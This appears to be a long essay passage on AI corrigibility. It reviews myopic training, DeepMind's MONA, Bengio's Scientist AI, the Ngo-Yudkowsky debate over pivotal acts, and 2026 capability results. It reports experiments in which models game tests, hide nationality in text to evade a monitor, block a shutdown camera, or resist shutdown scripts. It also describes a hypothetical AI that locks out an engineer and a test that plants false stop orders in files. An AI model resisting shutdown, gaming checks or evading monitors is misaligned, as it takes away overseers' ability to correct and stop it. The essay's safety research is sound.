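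### Myopia and counterfactual planning

Several researchers have tried to build the limit into the training or the planner. Myopic training rewards each action without counting rewards that arrive later. In 2014 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described an early, related idea, the approval-directed agent, which does whatever its overseer would approve of. Ngo himself published arguments against myopic training in 2020, a year before the dialogues. One was that an AI could learn to optimise in its own reasoning even though its training did not count later rewards.

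In Koen Holtman's counterfactual planning, from 2021, the AI keeps an accurate model of the real world but plans in an edited copy, then takes the chosen action in reality. The copy might leave out the effect of the shutdown button. In the example with ten steps, the planner would then expect to complete steps 4 to 10 whether or not it blocked the shutdown. Blocking it would lose 1 and gain nothing, so even a planner with a long horizon would leave the button alone.

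This works even if the AI knows about the button, which is an advantage over hiding the button, because there is no secret for the AI to discover. But the engineers need to find the button's effect in the AI's model and edit it. They can do that in a model they built by hand, but in a large neural network nothing labels where the effect is represented. The AI also plans as if nobody will ever stop it. It may dig up a road at step 2 because it expects to fill the hole at step 8, and a shutdown after step 3 would leave the hole unfilled.

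### MONA

The most thoroughly tested design of this kind is Google DeepMind's MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). The paper's senior author, Shah, had debated Yudkowsky in 2021. MONA addresses multi-step reward hacking, in which an AI takes more than one step to earn a high score in a way its designers wouldn't want.

Ordinary RL trains an AI to choose the action with the highest total of reward now and expected reward later. MONA trains it to maximise the reward for the current action alone, but adds an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task:

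*score of an action = immediate reward + overseer's approval*

The foresight therefore comes from the overseer. The AI can learn to lay foundations in step 1 for a house in step 50, because the overseer understands why houses need foundations. It has no incentive to do something in step 1 that makes a trick possible in step 50, unless the overseer happens to approve of it. Farquhar and colleagues proved a version of this in a formal model. An ordinary RL agent has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval.

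The researchers tested MONA in three small settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a piece of code and then wrote the code. It earned points for correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem. With ordinary RL, it learned to write very simple tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but better on a hidden set of good ones. The setting is rather artificial, because the researchers had told the model to be a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

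In the second, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten version. The researchers set up the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The model trained with ordinary RL learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summary, describing an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of an otherwise identical Welsh one. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference to its results.

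The monitor was meant to penalise the first model for any mention of nationality, but in one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded those mentions. The model still used the hidden code. The researchers think it was already inclined not to mention nationality before training, so its use of the code may not show that it had learned to deceive the monitor.

The third setting was a grid with two boxes that a simple agent could push into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the game after the first box went in, but an agent that blocked the camera with one box could get both into the hole. An agent with a horizon of one step pushed in one box, as intended, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers made the overseer's approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all.

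These experiments are about cheating and don't include a shutdown button, but the same reasoning applies to a shutdown that comes after the current step. An agent trained this way would learn to block the shutdown only if the overseer approved of blocking it. This holds even for a shutdown in the middle of a task, which a three-step horizon doesn't cover.

The protection disappears if the overseer's approval depends on what happens after a step, so the overseer has to judge whether the step seems good before seeing how it turns out. In the loan task, the researchers replaced the overseer's opinion with the result of letting a frozen copy of the model finish the job. The model learned to pass nationality to the copy, even though training was still myopic.

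One objection to MONA is that it gives up any plan too clever for the overseer to understand. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players thought was a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn. They argue that an AI trained this way can still far exceed human ability, because judging a plan is easier than inventing it. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, because they think people can still detect and correct those systems' cheating. They want it ready for AIs whose strategies people can no longer follow.

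The MONA paper also lists problems MONA doesn't fix. An AI can still mislead the overseer about the current step, so Ngo's 1% remains a problem in that form. Each step has to be small enough for the overseer to judge, and nobody knows how small that is for a strongly superhuman AI. MONA also only removes a reason to learn multi-step hacks. If an AI already has a character that favours them, it may keep using them, a danger the paper credits Ngo's 2020 essay with identifying.

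The overseer in the grid experiment was close to perfect because the researchers computed its approval from the behaviour they wanted. In the original data, agents trained with ordinary RL cheated in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while agents trained with MONA cheated in 0% and behaved as intended in 99.9%. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested overseers that had to learn what to approve. With the best of these, the agent also did not cheat, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

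The zero is weak evidence, because an agent that rarely gets a box into the hole won't master blocking the camera. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath attributes the failures to too little training. It is still an open question whether an agent trained for long enough under an imperfect overseer would learn to do the task or to cheat.

### Scientist AI

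Bengio's proposal removes the planner from the trained system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares an AI trained by reward to a bear cub that does tricks for fish but can take the fish once it is grown. An AI that understood where its rewards came from could take control of them, and would then have to stop people from switching it off. The paper concludes that the safest AI is one with no agency, and calls its version Scientist AI.

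LawZero, a non-profit whose research team Bengio leads, published a detailed safety argument for it in July 2026. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates the probability that a statement is true. It differs from a language model in how it treats text. If a minister says that unemployment is falling, the training data record as fact only that the minister said so. Whether unemployment is falling is a separate unknown that the system has to estimate. A story in which Harbour copies itself to another machine would be evidence about what novelists write, and the system would have no reason to continue the story.

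The system may predict the consequences of anything, including its own answers, but its training must never favour one version of it over another because of the effects of that version's answers. Suppose people ask whether a bank will fail by Friday. If the system publishes a probability of 5%, customers stay calm, and if it publishes 90%, they rush to withdraw their money, so either forecast would be about right. A system trained on the accuracy of its published forecasts could learn to cause whichever outcome was easier to predict. In Bengio and colleagues' design, a separate program chooses between the two forecasts by a written rule, such as picking the one with less expected harm.

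That outer program, called the scaffold, also withholds dangerous answers. It queries the predictor for the probability of some specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld, and compares the two in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. An answer that raises the probability from 1% to 2% adds about 0.7, and one that raises it from 1% to 1.2% adds about 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the scaffold would withhold the first answer and release the second.

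Training could still produce a schemer by accident. The reply of Bengio and colleagues is that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm on many questions in a coordinated way, that very few predictors of any given accuracy do this, and that nothing in the training seeks them out. Their theorem puts it as a product:

*chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R*

Here *R* is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any level of accuracy before training, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* is one in a trillion and *C* is a thousand, the chance is at most one in a billion. If *C* is also a trillion, the upper bound is 1, so the theorem rules out nothing.

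The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, so the argument depends on *C* and *R* being small, and nobody has measured either. Yudkowsky's second premise amounts to a prediction that *C* is large, because he expects training to converge on general search. Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden search would either show up in the explanations the system must give for its estimates or reduce its accuracy. But a predictor that skewed only a few crucial answers would lose very little accuracy. Bengio and colleagues restrict their claim to harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones, and they admit that a network could hold beliefs that it never expresses in words.

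Their result also leaves out agents that people build on top of the predictor, which is the case Yudkowsky raised with his one line of shell command. They propose putting any agency into code that people can inspect, and having the predictor check each action before the agent takes it. The list of harms to check for could include "the AI resists shutdown", and that check would be as reliable as the predictor's estimate of that harm. So far the proposal is a set of requirements, and the step that sorts facts from claims, for instance, doesn't yet have a finished algorithm.

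In the first dialogue, Yudkowsky had considered a similar AI that does science only on observations it had no part in causing, such as data from a particle collider it neither built nor ran. He said this would be less dangerous than an AI that designs its own experiments, although training might still produce the more dangerous kind if that happened to be a simple solution. He also said he couldn't think of any pivotal act that the less dangerous kind could perform.

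## The objection that such systems do little powerful work

Yudkowsky often agreed that the safe designs Ngo described were less dangerous, but he raised much the same objection to each one, asking what anyone could do with it. In the first dialogue, he said that if a rock could save the world, he could build Ngo "a very safe rock". In Shah and Yudkowsky, he said that an AI whose plans are too weak to have inhumanly big consequences is "strategically isomorphic to a rock", meaning that the world ends up the same with or without it.

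The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Only work above a certain level matters, because anything less leaves other people free to build an AI that destroys the world.
2. Work above that level needs a deep, general search for outcomes, and that search is what makes an AI dangerous.
3. An AI weak enough to be safe is therefore no more use than a rock.

Yudkowsky agreed that safe AIs can do some things well. When Ngo said that AIs already beat humans at quite a few tasks without a search general enough even to try to take over the world, Yudkowsky answered "Indubitably".

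### Two thresholds

Shah replied that many precautions raise the level of intelligence at which an AI could cause extinction, even though they don't solve the problem. For example, an AI that only writes plans could cause extinction only by writing one so complicated that the people carrying it out didn't realise where it led. Shah thought there was a real chance that such precautions would keep working up to the level of intelligence needed for a pivotal act. Ngo added that humans are general intelligences too, and most of them couldn't destroy the world if they tried.

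Whether a pivotal act can be done safely depends on whether AIs become capable of it before they become lethal. Suppose, on an invented scale, that the act takes an AI of level 80 and that AIs become lethal at level 60. Nobody can then perform the act safely. If precautions raise the lethal level to 90, builders can work safely between 80 and 90. If governments cooperate well enough that an AI of level 50 can be decisive, builders can work safely between 50 and 60 without any precautions. Premise 2 is in effect the claim that precautions won't create a safe range, because whatever gets an AI to level 80 also makes it lethal.

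Ngo tried to lower the first threshold by suggesting that AIs could help monitor every AGI project, so that the United States and China could work on a joint one without either fearing that the other was racing in secret. Yudkowsky thought countries would never accept enough monitoring to make a difference, and pointed out that the AI would do little of the work in this plan anyway. He became slightly more optimistic about the politics after Carl Shulman argued that a ban on advanced AI would be easier than it looked, because the best chips all depend on one company, ASML, for the machines that make them. Yudkowsky allowed that controlling the chips might take international cooperation on the scale of the First World War rather than the Second, though he doubted the control would last. Premise 1 therefore depends partly on what governments will do, which the theory of minds can't settle.

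For premise 2, Yudkowsky used the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. He didn't believe that the kind of thinking used for protein folding would be enough to design nanomachines. If it were, he said, people could perhaps design them with AlphaFold 3, which would be as safe as AlphaFold 2. DeepMind later released an AlphaFold 3, in 2024, and nobody has built a nanofactory with it, which is consistent with his view but only limited evidence for it.

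Ngo thought an AI could have a little or a lot of the ability to plan effects on the world, depending on its training data. Yudkowsky answered that making one mRNA vaccine in the 16th century would not be much easier than making a hundred million. Most of the difficulty is in the science and the factories, which must exist before the first dose.

### Three kinds of powerful work

"Powerful work" can mean work that people will pay for, work that no human expert could do, or pivotal work. These don't always go together. A chess program plays far better than any human, but it doesn't earn much or stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. A chatbot that answers customers' questions may earn a lot while doing only what a trained clerk could do. Yudkowsky's first premise is only about pivotal work.

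Ngo expected the other two kinds to come first and change the situation. He thought people would use early AGIs to create great wealth and make scientific advances, and that by then the world would take the prospect of AGI much more seriously. He also hoped that AIs would do alignment research faster than people can.

Yudkowsky suspected that optimists switch between meanings of "helpful AI" without noticing. He thought they imagine it handing over complete recipes for nanofactories when asked how powerful it would be, but giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it would be. He challenged Shah to say concretely what a safe AI would do for alignment research.

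Shah gave three examples. An AI could label the parts of a neural network with names that people understand, rewrite the network as readable code, or search for inputs that make another AI misbehave. People could then use those inputs for testing or further training. Yudkowsky had thought of similar things, and estimated that if somebody tested 60 of his ideas for making networks transparent, about three would work. But he expected those three only to provide better evidence that an AI was planning to kill people, with no way to stop it. Shah's third example does include a way to change the AI, though Shah expected Yudkowsky to call it "playing tricks with loss functions".

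When Shah also mentioned literature reviews, Yudkowsky replied that if those could save the world, people should already be spending $50 million to have humans write them. This is a good test for work that money can already buy, but it fails when too few people can do the work at all. For example, no amount of money in 2021 would have hired a mathematician who could prove the Riemann hypothesis.

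### What they expected in 2021

Ngo began his notes of 25 September by observing that chess, Go, StarCraft and protein folding had been mastered by AIs far less general than people had thought necessary. He expected this to continue until after AIs were superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many types of scientific research.

Yudkowsky wrote that he was "pretty fine with something proving the Riemann Hypothesis before the world ends", but he was not so fine with an AI designing nanomachines that factories built from proteins could make. He called these different orders of problem, and thought it no coincidence that only the second could lead to a pivotal act. He said that if aliens offered a safe superintelligence in exchange for a computer-checkable proof of the ABC conjecture, building a theorem prover would immediately become the obvious thing to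 work on.

He gave three reasons why science is more dangerous than proving theorems. People have to understand and judge scientific results, while a computer can check a proof. A scientist forms hypotheses about the real world, so an AI scientist has to model that world. It may also have to design experiments, which means planning actions for their effects. He considered it lethally dangerous for an AI to engineer nanomachines, and even more dangerous for it to write AI code or model human psychology in great detail. He thought an AI would need to do both of the latter to solve the alignment problem for us, so he rejected Ngo's favourite pivotal act.

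He also predicted that AIs descended from current methods would be extremely liable to generalise to taking over the world if they became sufficiently superhuman at some task. He expected this to happen more slowly with theorem proving, and saw profitable tasks as much more of a problem.

Soares expected that AIs made of "zillions of shallow patterns" would neither save the world nor destroy it. He thought the real difficulties would start after a phase shift, when AIs began to make deep plans. He was putting almost none of his effort into aligning the shallow kind. He admitted that GPT had surprised him and that he might keep being surprised.

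Yudkowsky doubted that stacking more layers would lead to a GPT-6 that was a true AGI. OpenAI has since produced a GPT-6, but his doubt is hard to judge because AI companies no longer rely on size and prediction alone, and he and Ngo never agreed on what would count as a true AGI.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size.

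Hardly anyone expected a proof so soon. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was about 2035 just before the announcement, and in the 2040s as recently as July. Yudkowsky gave no date in 2021, but his relaxed remark has held up better than most of the forecasts from 2026.

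The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) reports that Alpöge didn't write a conventional paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Volunteers needed about a day to verify the proof. They confirmed that the formal statement correctly expresses the hypothesis and that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They also ran the proof through several independent checkers. Mathematicians could therefore be sure of the result before anyone understood the argument.

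This sets mathematics apart from the work Yudkowsky feared. A computer might confirm that 17 million lines of instructions for building nanomachines describe a machine that would work, but not that people would be glad to have switched it on. Yudkowsky had made this point to Shah, saying that once you talk about actual instructions for placing trillions of atoms, you see that no human could check what all the instructions were for.

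He had also thought that a mathematician built like GPT-3 would need an outer program to direct its search. Alpöge provided some of that direction himself. In the letter that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says he combined two ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the corresponding real problem. He says Claude then "far outpaced me" and came up with dozens of steps that astonished him. Other results needed much less guidance. According to the *Quanta Magazine* report that Torres summarises, OpenAI released hundreds at once in October, most of them from a single prompt.

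### A canary and a rock

Yudkowsky reacted to the proof with alarm. He called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and compared the news to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is not yet weapons-grade. He expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI.

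This doesn't contradict what he said in 2021, because a warning sign is supposed to come before the disaster. *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) points out that he had named the hypothesis as a dangerous threshold before it was proved. But taken together, his two remarks make the proof little evidence for or against premise 2. He had allowed that a shallow system might prove something like the ABC conjecture, so a proof of the Riemann hypothesis neither refutes him nor shows that hard work requires a deep, general search.

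Another of Yudkowsky's remarks in the first dialogue was more open to being proved wrong. He said that a "village-idiot-level AGI", trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, but that he was more concerned about one at Einstein's level. Claude has now helped to prove something that no mathematician had managed to prove for more than 160 years, and no catastrophe followed. This is slight evidence against his view, and it would be stronger if he had said how likely he thought a catastrophe was.

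Snider thinks the proof is good news. AI became superhuman at research before it could act with broad autonomy in the real world, which Snider considers lucky for safety. Ngo predicted roughly this order. But Snider says the order came about by coincidence, since the companies were also training for autonomy, and we can't infer from it how long the gap will last.

Ngo was less right about what kind of AI would do it. He expected the trend of programs like AlphaGo, which could do only one thing, to continue. Claude also writes code, drafts letters and talks to people about their problems. Yudkowsky's analogy of the red and blue cars seems the better guide here, because the companies found it easier to build one system with all these abilities than a superhuman mathematician with none of the others.

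Williams raises the possibility that the ability to prove great theorems doesn't carry over far beyond mathematics and coding, so the same AI might struggle to plan a wedding. This would be a reason to worry less about the danger, but it would also support Yudkowsky's objection, because an AI with such narrow abilities could not stop every other company and country from building a dangerous AI.

Two other results from 2026 have the same limitation. In July, Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reports that the attack took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The attack effectively halves the key's strength, which for a 128-bit key would cut the work of breaking it by a factor of 2<sup>64</sup>,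 or about 18 billion billion.

In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that multiplying two large *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*<sup>2.25</sup> steps and no fewer, as Andreas Maier (November 2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. For *n* = 10,000, that is about a billion steps, ignoring constant factors, compared with a trillion for the method taught in schools. Both results go beyond what human experts had managed, but both are mathematics, or close to it, and others can check them without trusting the AI.

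### Writing the code for AI

The work that AI now does inside AI companies is a harder test for Yudkowsky, because he put writing AI code at the dangerous end of his list. Claude wrote more than 90% of the code contributed at Anthropic in September 2026, according to a securities filing covered in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, October 2026). Daily code contributions per engineer were over 45 times the 2024 level. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, though, because a bad programmer can also write a lot of code.

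In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

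The tasks are also getting longer. Ngo's imaginary scientist worked well for a few hours or days and then forgot what it was doing. The strongest models of late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

AIs write most of the code at a leading AI company, and this has not caused a global catastrophe. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that he was talking about an AI that solves alignment for us, not this sort of coding. He told Shah that such an AI would set aside today's "giant inscrutable matrices" and build something people could understand. Claude is helping to make bigger matrices, while people direct and review its work.

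That reply saves the forecast but weakens it. If writing AI code is dangerous only above an unstated level, we can learn little about a task's danger from its name, and a great deal of profitable work falls below that level. Yudkowsky had expected profitable tasks to be much more problematic than theorem proving. So far they have not produced a takeover, though he could say that the AIs aren't "sufficiently superhuman" at them yet.

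An AI that doubles the pace of research is also not much like a rock. Ngo expected AI to change the strategic situation well before anyone performed a pivotal act, and it has, but the change so far is hardly the one he hoped for. On Yudkowsky's view, these systems may be worse than a rock, because faster progress leaves less time to work out how to make AI safe.

### Changing people's minds

Ngo's other suggestion for a pivotal act was to use AI to produce arguments and demonstrations that would frighten the world's leaders into slowing down. Yudkowsky took this to mean superhuman manipulation, which he called "an incredibly dangerous domain" and just about the worst one to try to align.

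AI has since overtaken skilled people at persuasion in some settings. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

This matters for premise 2 because Yudkowsky treated skill with people as coming with dangerous generality. AI now has at least some of this skill, and people use it to raise money for charity. But persuading a stranger to donate is much easier than persuading a government to shut down its chip factories or an engineer to let an AI out. The study is much better evidence that AI can exceed experts in a domain Yudkowsky feared than that it can do so safely at the level he had in mind.

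He may also have been too quick to equate convincing people with manipulating them. The Riemann proof changed many minds about AI without Claude trying to persuade anyone. Mowshowitz reports that within days, prediction market traders raised their estimate of the chance that somebody would resolve P versus NP, another famous problem, before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%, though he thinks they overreacted. A demonstration can convince people because it is real, which is closer to what Ngo suggested. This one hasn't persuaded world leaders to halt AI development, so it wasn't a pivotal act either.

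### Can anyone test the claim in advance?

No AI has performed a pivotal act, and very little short of one could prove Yudkowsky wrong. If an AI does something impressive but other people can still build a dangerous AI, the act wasn't pivotal. If an AI powerful enough for a pivotal act kills everyone, he was right. Only a safe pivotal act would refute him, and by then nobody would need the argument. Ngo made a similar point in 2021, when he said the framing "builds in doom by default". Yudkowsky offered to discuss it, but they chose another topic.

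A claim about a threshold can be true even if nobody can test it below the threshold. If an engineer says a bridge will collapse under 40 tonnes, we don't refute her by driving a 10-tonne lorry across. But we can ask her how far the bridge should bend under 10, 20 and 30 tonnes, and trust her less if it doesn't bend at all.

Yudkowsky and Soares made a few predictions of that kind. Yudkowsky mostly expected less than five years to pass between AGI of roughly human ability and AGI that could destroy the world if someone scaled it up, though he warned that he might be surprised. If we start counting when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the five years end in March 2028. He could reasonably start later, since GPT-4 lacked many human abilities.

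Soares predicted a phase shift in which AIs' planning suddenly becomes deeper. If AIs instead keep improving gradually until they can run large engineering projects, that would be evidence against his view and for Shah's. Progress since 2021 has been extremely fast, but we can't tell from a list of achievements whether AIs have only improved quickly or have also changed in kind.

Yudkowsky also said that an AI might turn out to design nanomachines by combining a vast number of shallow patterns, without ever learning enough to notice the humans around it. He counted this among the more plausible miracles but did not expect it. An AI that did such advanced engineering but understood almost nothing about people would be strong evidence against premise 2, and it could appear before anyone attempted a pivotal act. General-purpose models such as Claude are almost the opposite, since they learned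 about people first.

The achievements of 2026 support Ngo's side only if the systems behind them lack the kind of search that Yudkowsky fears. If Claude proves theorems and writes code by searching for outcomes, then premise 2 may be right, and it is surprising that people have used such a search for so long without disaster.

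## Whether today's capable language models pursue goals

The corrigibility of today's language models depends on whether they have the kind of goal that leads an AI to resist correction. Ngo based his hopes on GPT-3, but developers have since changed how they train language models.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Training still starts with predicting text. Developers then give the model tools and tasks, such as fixing a bug in a program, and let it work for many steps. Another program scores the result, often by running tests, and RL trains the model on those scores. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a Chinese model, describes methods for learning from varied tasks that take many steps. The developer, Z.ai, used a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces to make a later version, GLM-5.3, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

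In a common form of RL, the model might try to fix the same bug eight times and succeed twice. If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure 0.25 below. Training makes every choice in the successful attempts more likely and every choice in the failed ones less likely, in proportion to those differences. If the model read an error log at step 3 and the tests passed at step 60, reading the log gets some of the credit.

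RL removes the main reason for thinking that training gives a language model no preferences about what happens next. In prediction training, the network's guesses never changed the text that followed, but in RL its choices affect everything that follows, and training strengthens those choices according to their results.

Suppose the owners of Harbour, the AI that runs a container port, train it in a simulator and score each day by how many containers it moves. On some days a simulated engineer switches it off at noon, when it has moved 500. On days when it happens to lock the engineer out, it moves 1,000. Reinforcement learning (RL) will strengthen whatever led it to lock the engineer out. The owners could avoid this by discarding the interrupted days, and if no engineer appears in the simulator, Harbour learns nothing directly about shutdown. So RL doesn't guarantee that a model will resist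 shutdown, but GPT-3's lack of goals is no longer good evidence about its successors.

### Wanting, seen from outside

By 2023 some people were asking when those who had expected AI "agents" would admit that language models didn't seem to want anything. Soares answered in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) that the models were also bad at long tasks, such as large, novel engineering projects, and that this was more or less the same fact as their not seeming to want anything.

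Soares meant wanting "in the behaviorist sense", which concerns what a system does, not what it feels. A system wants an outcome in this sense if it keeps heading for it from many starting points and despite many obstacles, like Yudkowsky's imaginary blender that always gets to the apples. Soares argued that long tasks in the real world require this because something always goes wrong, and a system that is diverted by each setback won't finish. He added, with less argument, that the target needn't be the one its developers trained it on. Such a system would treat shutdown as another obstacle, as in his laser comparison.

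Paul Christiano objected in the comments that a system may be good at working out which action leads to the most X without wanting X, and will work on Y instead if someone asks. If its aims come from the prompt, people can change them by changing the prompt. Christiano thought Soares was using "want" in two senses. In the first, any system that completes a long task wanted to complete it, by definition. In the second, a system that wants something will undermine its operators' safety tests. A courier who finds a way round every closed road wants to deliver the parcel in the first sense, but will still turn back if the sender phones to ask.

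Soares argued that the system must keep running and replanning because nobody can write out a complete plan in advance for a world full of surprises, or even for a game of chess. With 30 possible replies to each move, a plan has to cover about 24 million sequences after five replies. Another commenter answered that people could ask the system for a good next action at each point. If a person rates each hour of a six-month project by how promising the work looks, the AI may come to pursue good hourly ratings rather than the final outcome. This approach is close to the idea behind MONA, and as with MONA, nobody knows how much it would reduce performance.

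Christiano also asked for an example of a task that AI couldn't do until it started to want things. He suspected that Soares would still be writing such posts after AI had made research ten times faster. He predicted that a system that earns high reward in many different settings is particularly likely to want reward, or something that reliably comes with it.

Byrnes, reviewing the essay later, thought its main point was correct and well known. Investors who complain that AI can't run a company are describing the same thing as safety researchers who are relieved that it doesn't pursue long-term goals. But he listed three ways this might not end badly. The AI might also want to act with integrity, and want it enough to override its other aims. Its wants might take a form that never makes betrayal look attractive. Or people might stay involved and not build AIs that pursue long-term goals by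 themselves. Soares's thesis could therefore be true of today's models without making them incorrigible.

### Four explanations for resistance

A model that avoids a shutdown could be doing so for at least four reasons, and what would stop this behavior depends on which reason is the right one.

| Explanation | Why it resists | What should change its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A goal of its own | Shutdown would end its pursuit of the goal | Its chances of success, but not a clearer order |
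| Pursuit of the assigned task | The task would remain unfinished | Cancelling the task, or saying that the stop order comes first |
| Reward-seeking | It expects stopping to lower its score | A new belief about what earns a high score |
| Imitation of a character | The character it is playing would resist | A different role, or different training texts |

A model with a goal of its own is the biggest threat to corrigibility, because no instruction removes its reason to resist and it may obey only until it can resist successfully. A model that pursues its assigned task resists only when an order to stop conflicts with that task, so its operators can fix the problem if they foresee it. A reward-seeker accepts correction as long as it thinks doing so earns a good score. An imitator is as safe as the character it is currently imitating, which may be very safe or may be an unsafe one like Harbour.

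### Palisade's maths problems

In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of trials.

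Telling the models to allow the shutdown cut resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the researchers told it to comply even if this interrupted its task. Its resistance fell to 2% only when an instruction placed shutdown above every other order. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that most models resisted more when Palisade moved the instruction to allow shutdown into the system prompt, which contains the standing orders a developer gives a model before the conversation starts. None of the four explanations predicts this increase.

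In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used a stricter standard, counting anything other than an immediate request for the next problem as a failure to comply. Without advance warning, Gemini complied in 7% of 1,000 trials. When the user told it beforehand that a shutdown might come and that it must comply, it complied in 84%. When the user also made clear that shutdown mattered more than the maths, and that Gemini should comply by asking for the next problem, it complied every time. With no failures in 1,000 trials, the true failure rate under that wording is probably below about 0.3%.

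The researchers then told Gemini that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model, and it still complied every time. It also always complied when the shutdown order came after it had submitted its answers. With the clearer wording, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 of their trials.

Pursuit of the assigned task fits these results best. A model that strongly wanted to survive, or one playing an AI that fears death, should have resisted when it learned that it would be wiped. But Gemini may have been playing a different role, because in 89% of the failures after a warning, it raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle. Reward-seeking also remains possible, because a clearer order changes what a model would expect a grader to want. Researchers could distinguish reward-seeking from pursuit of the task by telling a model that nobody will score its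 answers but that the user still needs them.

Palisade's researchers agreed that the cause was mostly something like a drive to finish tasks, and said they had never claimed a drive to survive. The dispute was about what this implies. One commenter on the DeepMind post said the models had recognised that avoiding shutdown helps with their goals, which is the reasoning that people in the field worry about. Explicit instructions outweighed that reasoning, but nobody can write an instruction against every harmful shortcut. One of the post's authors replied that "being shut down will stop me from finishing this task" is narrower than a general tendency towards self-preservation, and that the narrow version explains everything they saw.

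The narrow version supports Yudkowsky's third premise in this setting, since the models treated shutdown as one more obstacle until someone told them not to. It gives much weaker support to his fourth premise, that an exemption for human correction is unnatural, because a few sentences of instruction were enough to add one. Thorstad adds that the task involved no serious harm, and that one experiment on one kind of task can't show what more dangerous systems would do.

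### 63,000 orders to stop

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested shutdown much more widely in *ShutdownMod*. The team included Thornley, who proved the theorems about shutdown buttons. They took 150 recordings of AI agents at work, cut each off at ten points, added one of six orders to stop, and asked a model what it would do next. The recordings came from two sets of benchmark tasks and from real conversations with software developers. They ran 63,000 tests across seven models.

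An order to stop might come from an impostor, so the researchers gave the models a way to check its digital signature. With this check, models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one benchmark, 3.6% on the other and 1.4% in the developers' conversations. The researchers also ran a smaller test without the check, and another in which they hid a false order in a file or query result that the model read. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2, the benchmark on which models resisted most.

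| Model | Did not comply, check available | Did not comply, no check | Stopped for a planted order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

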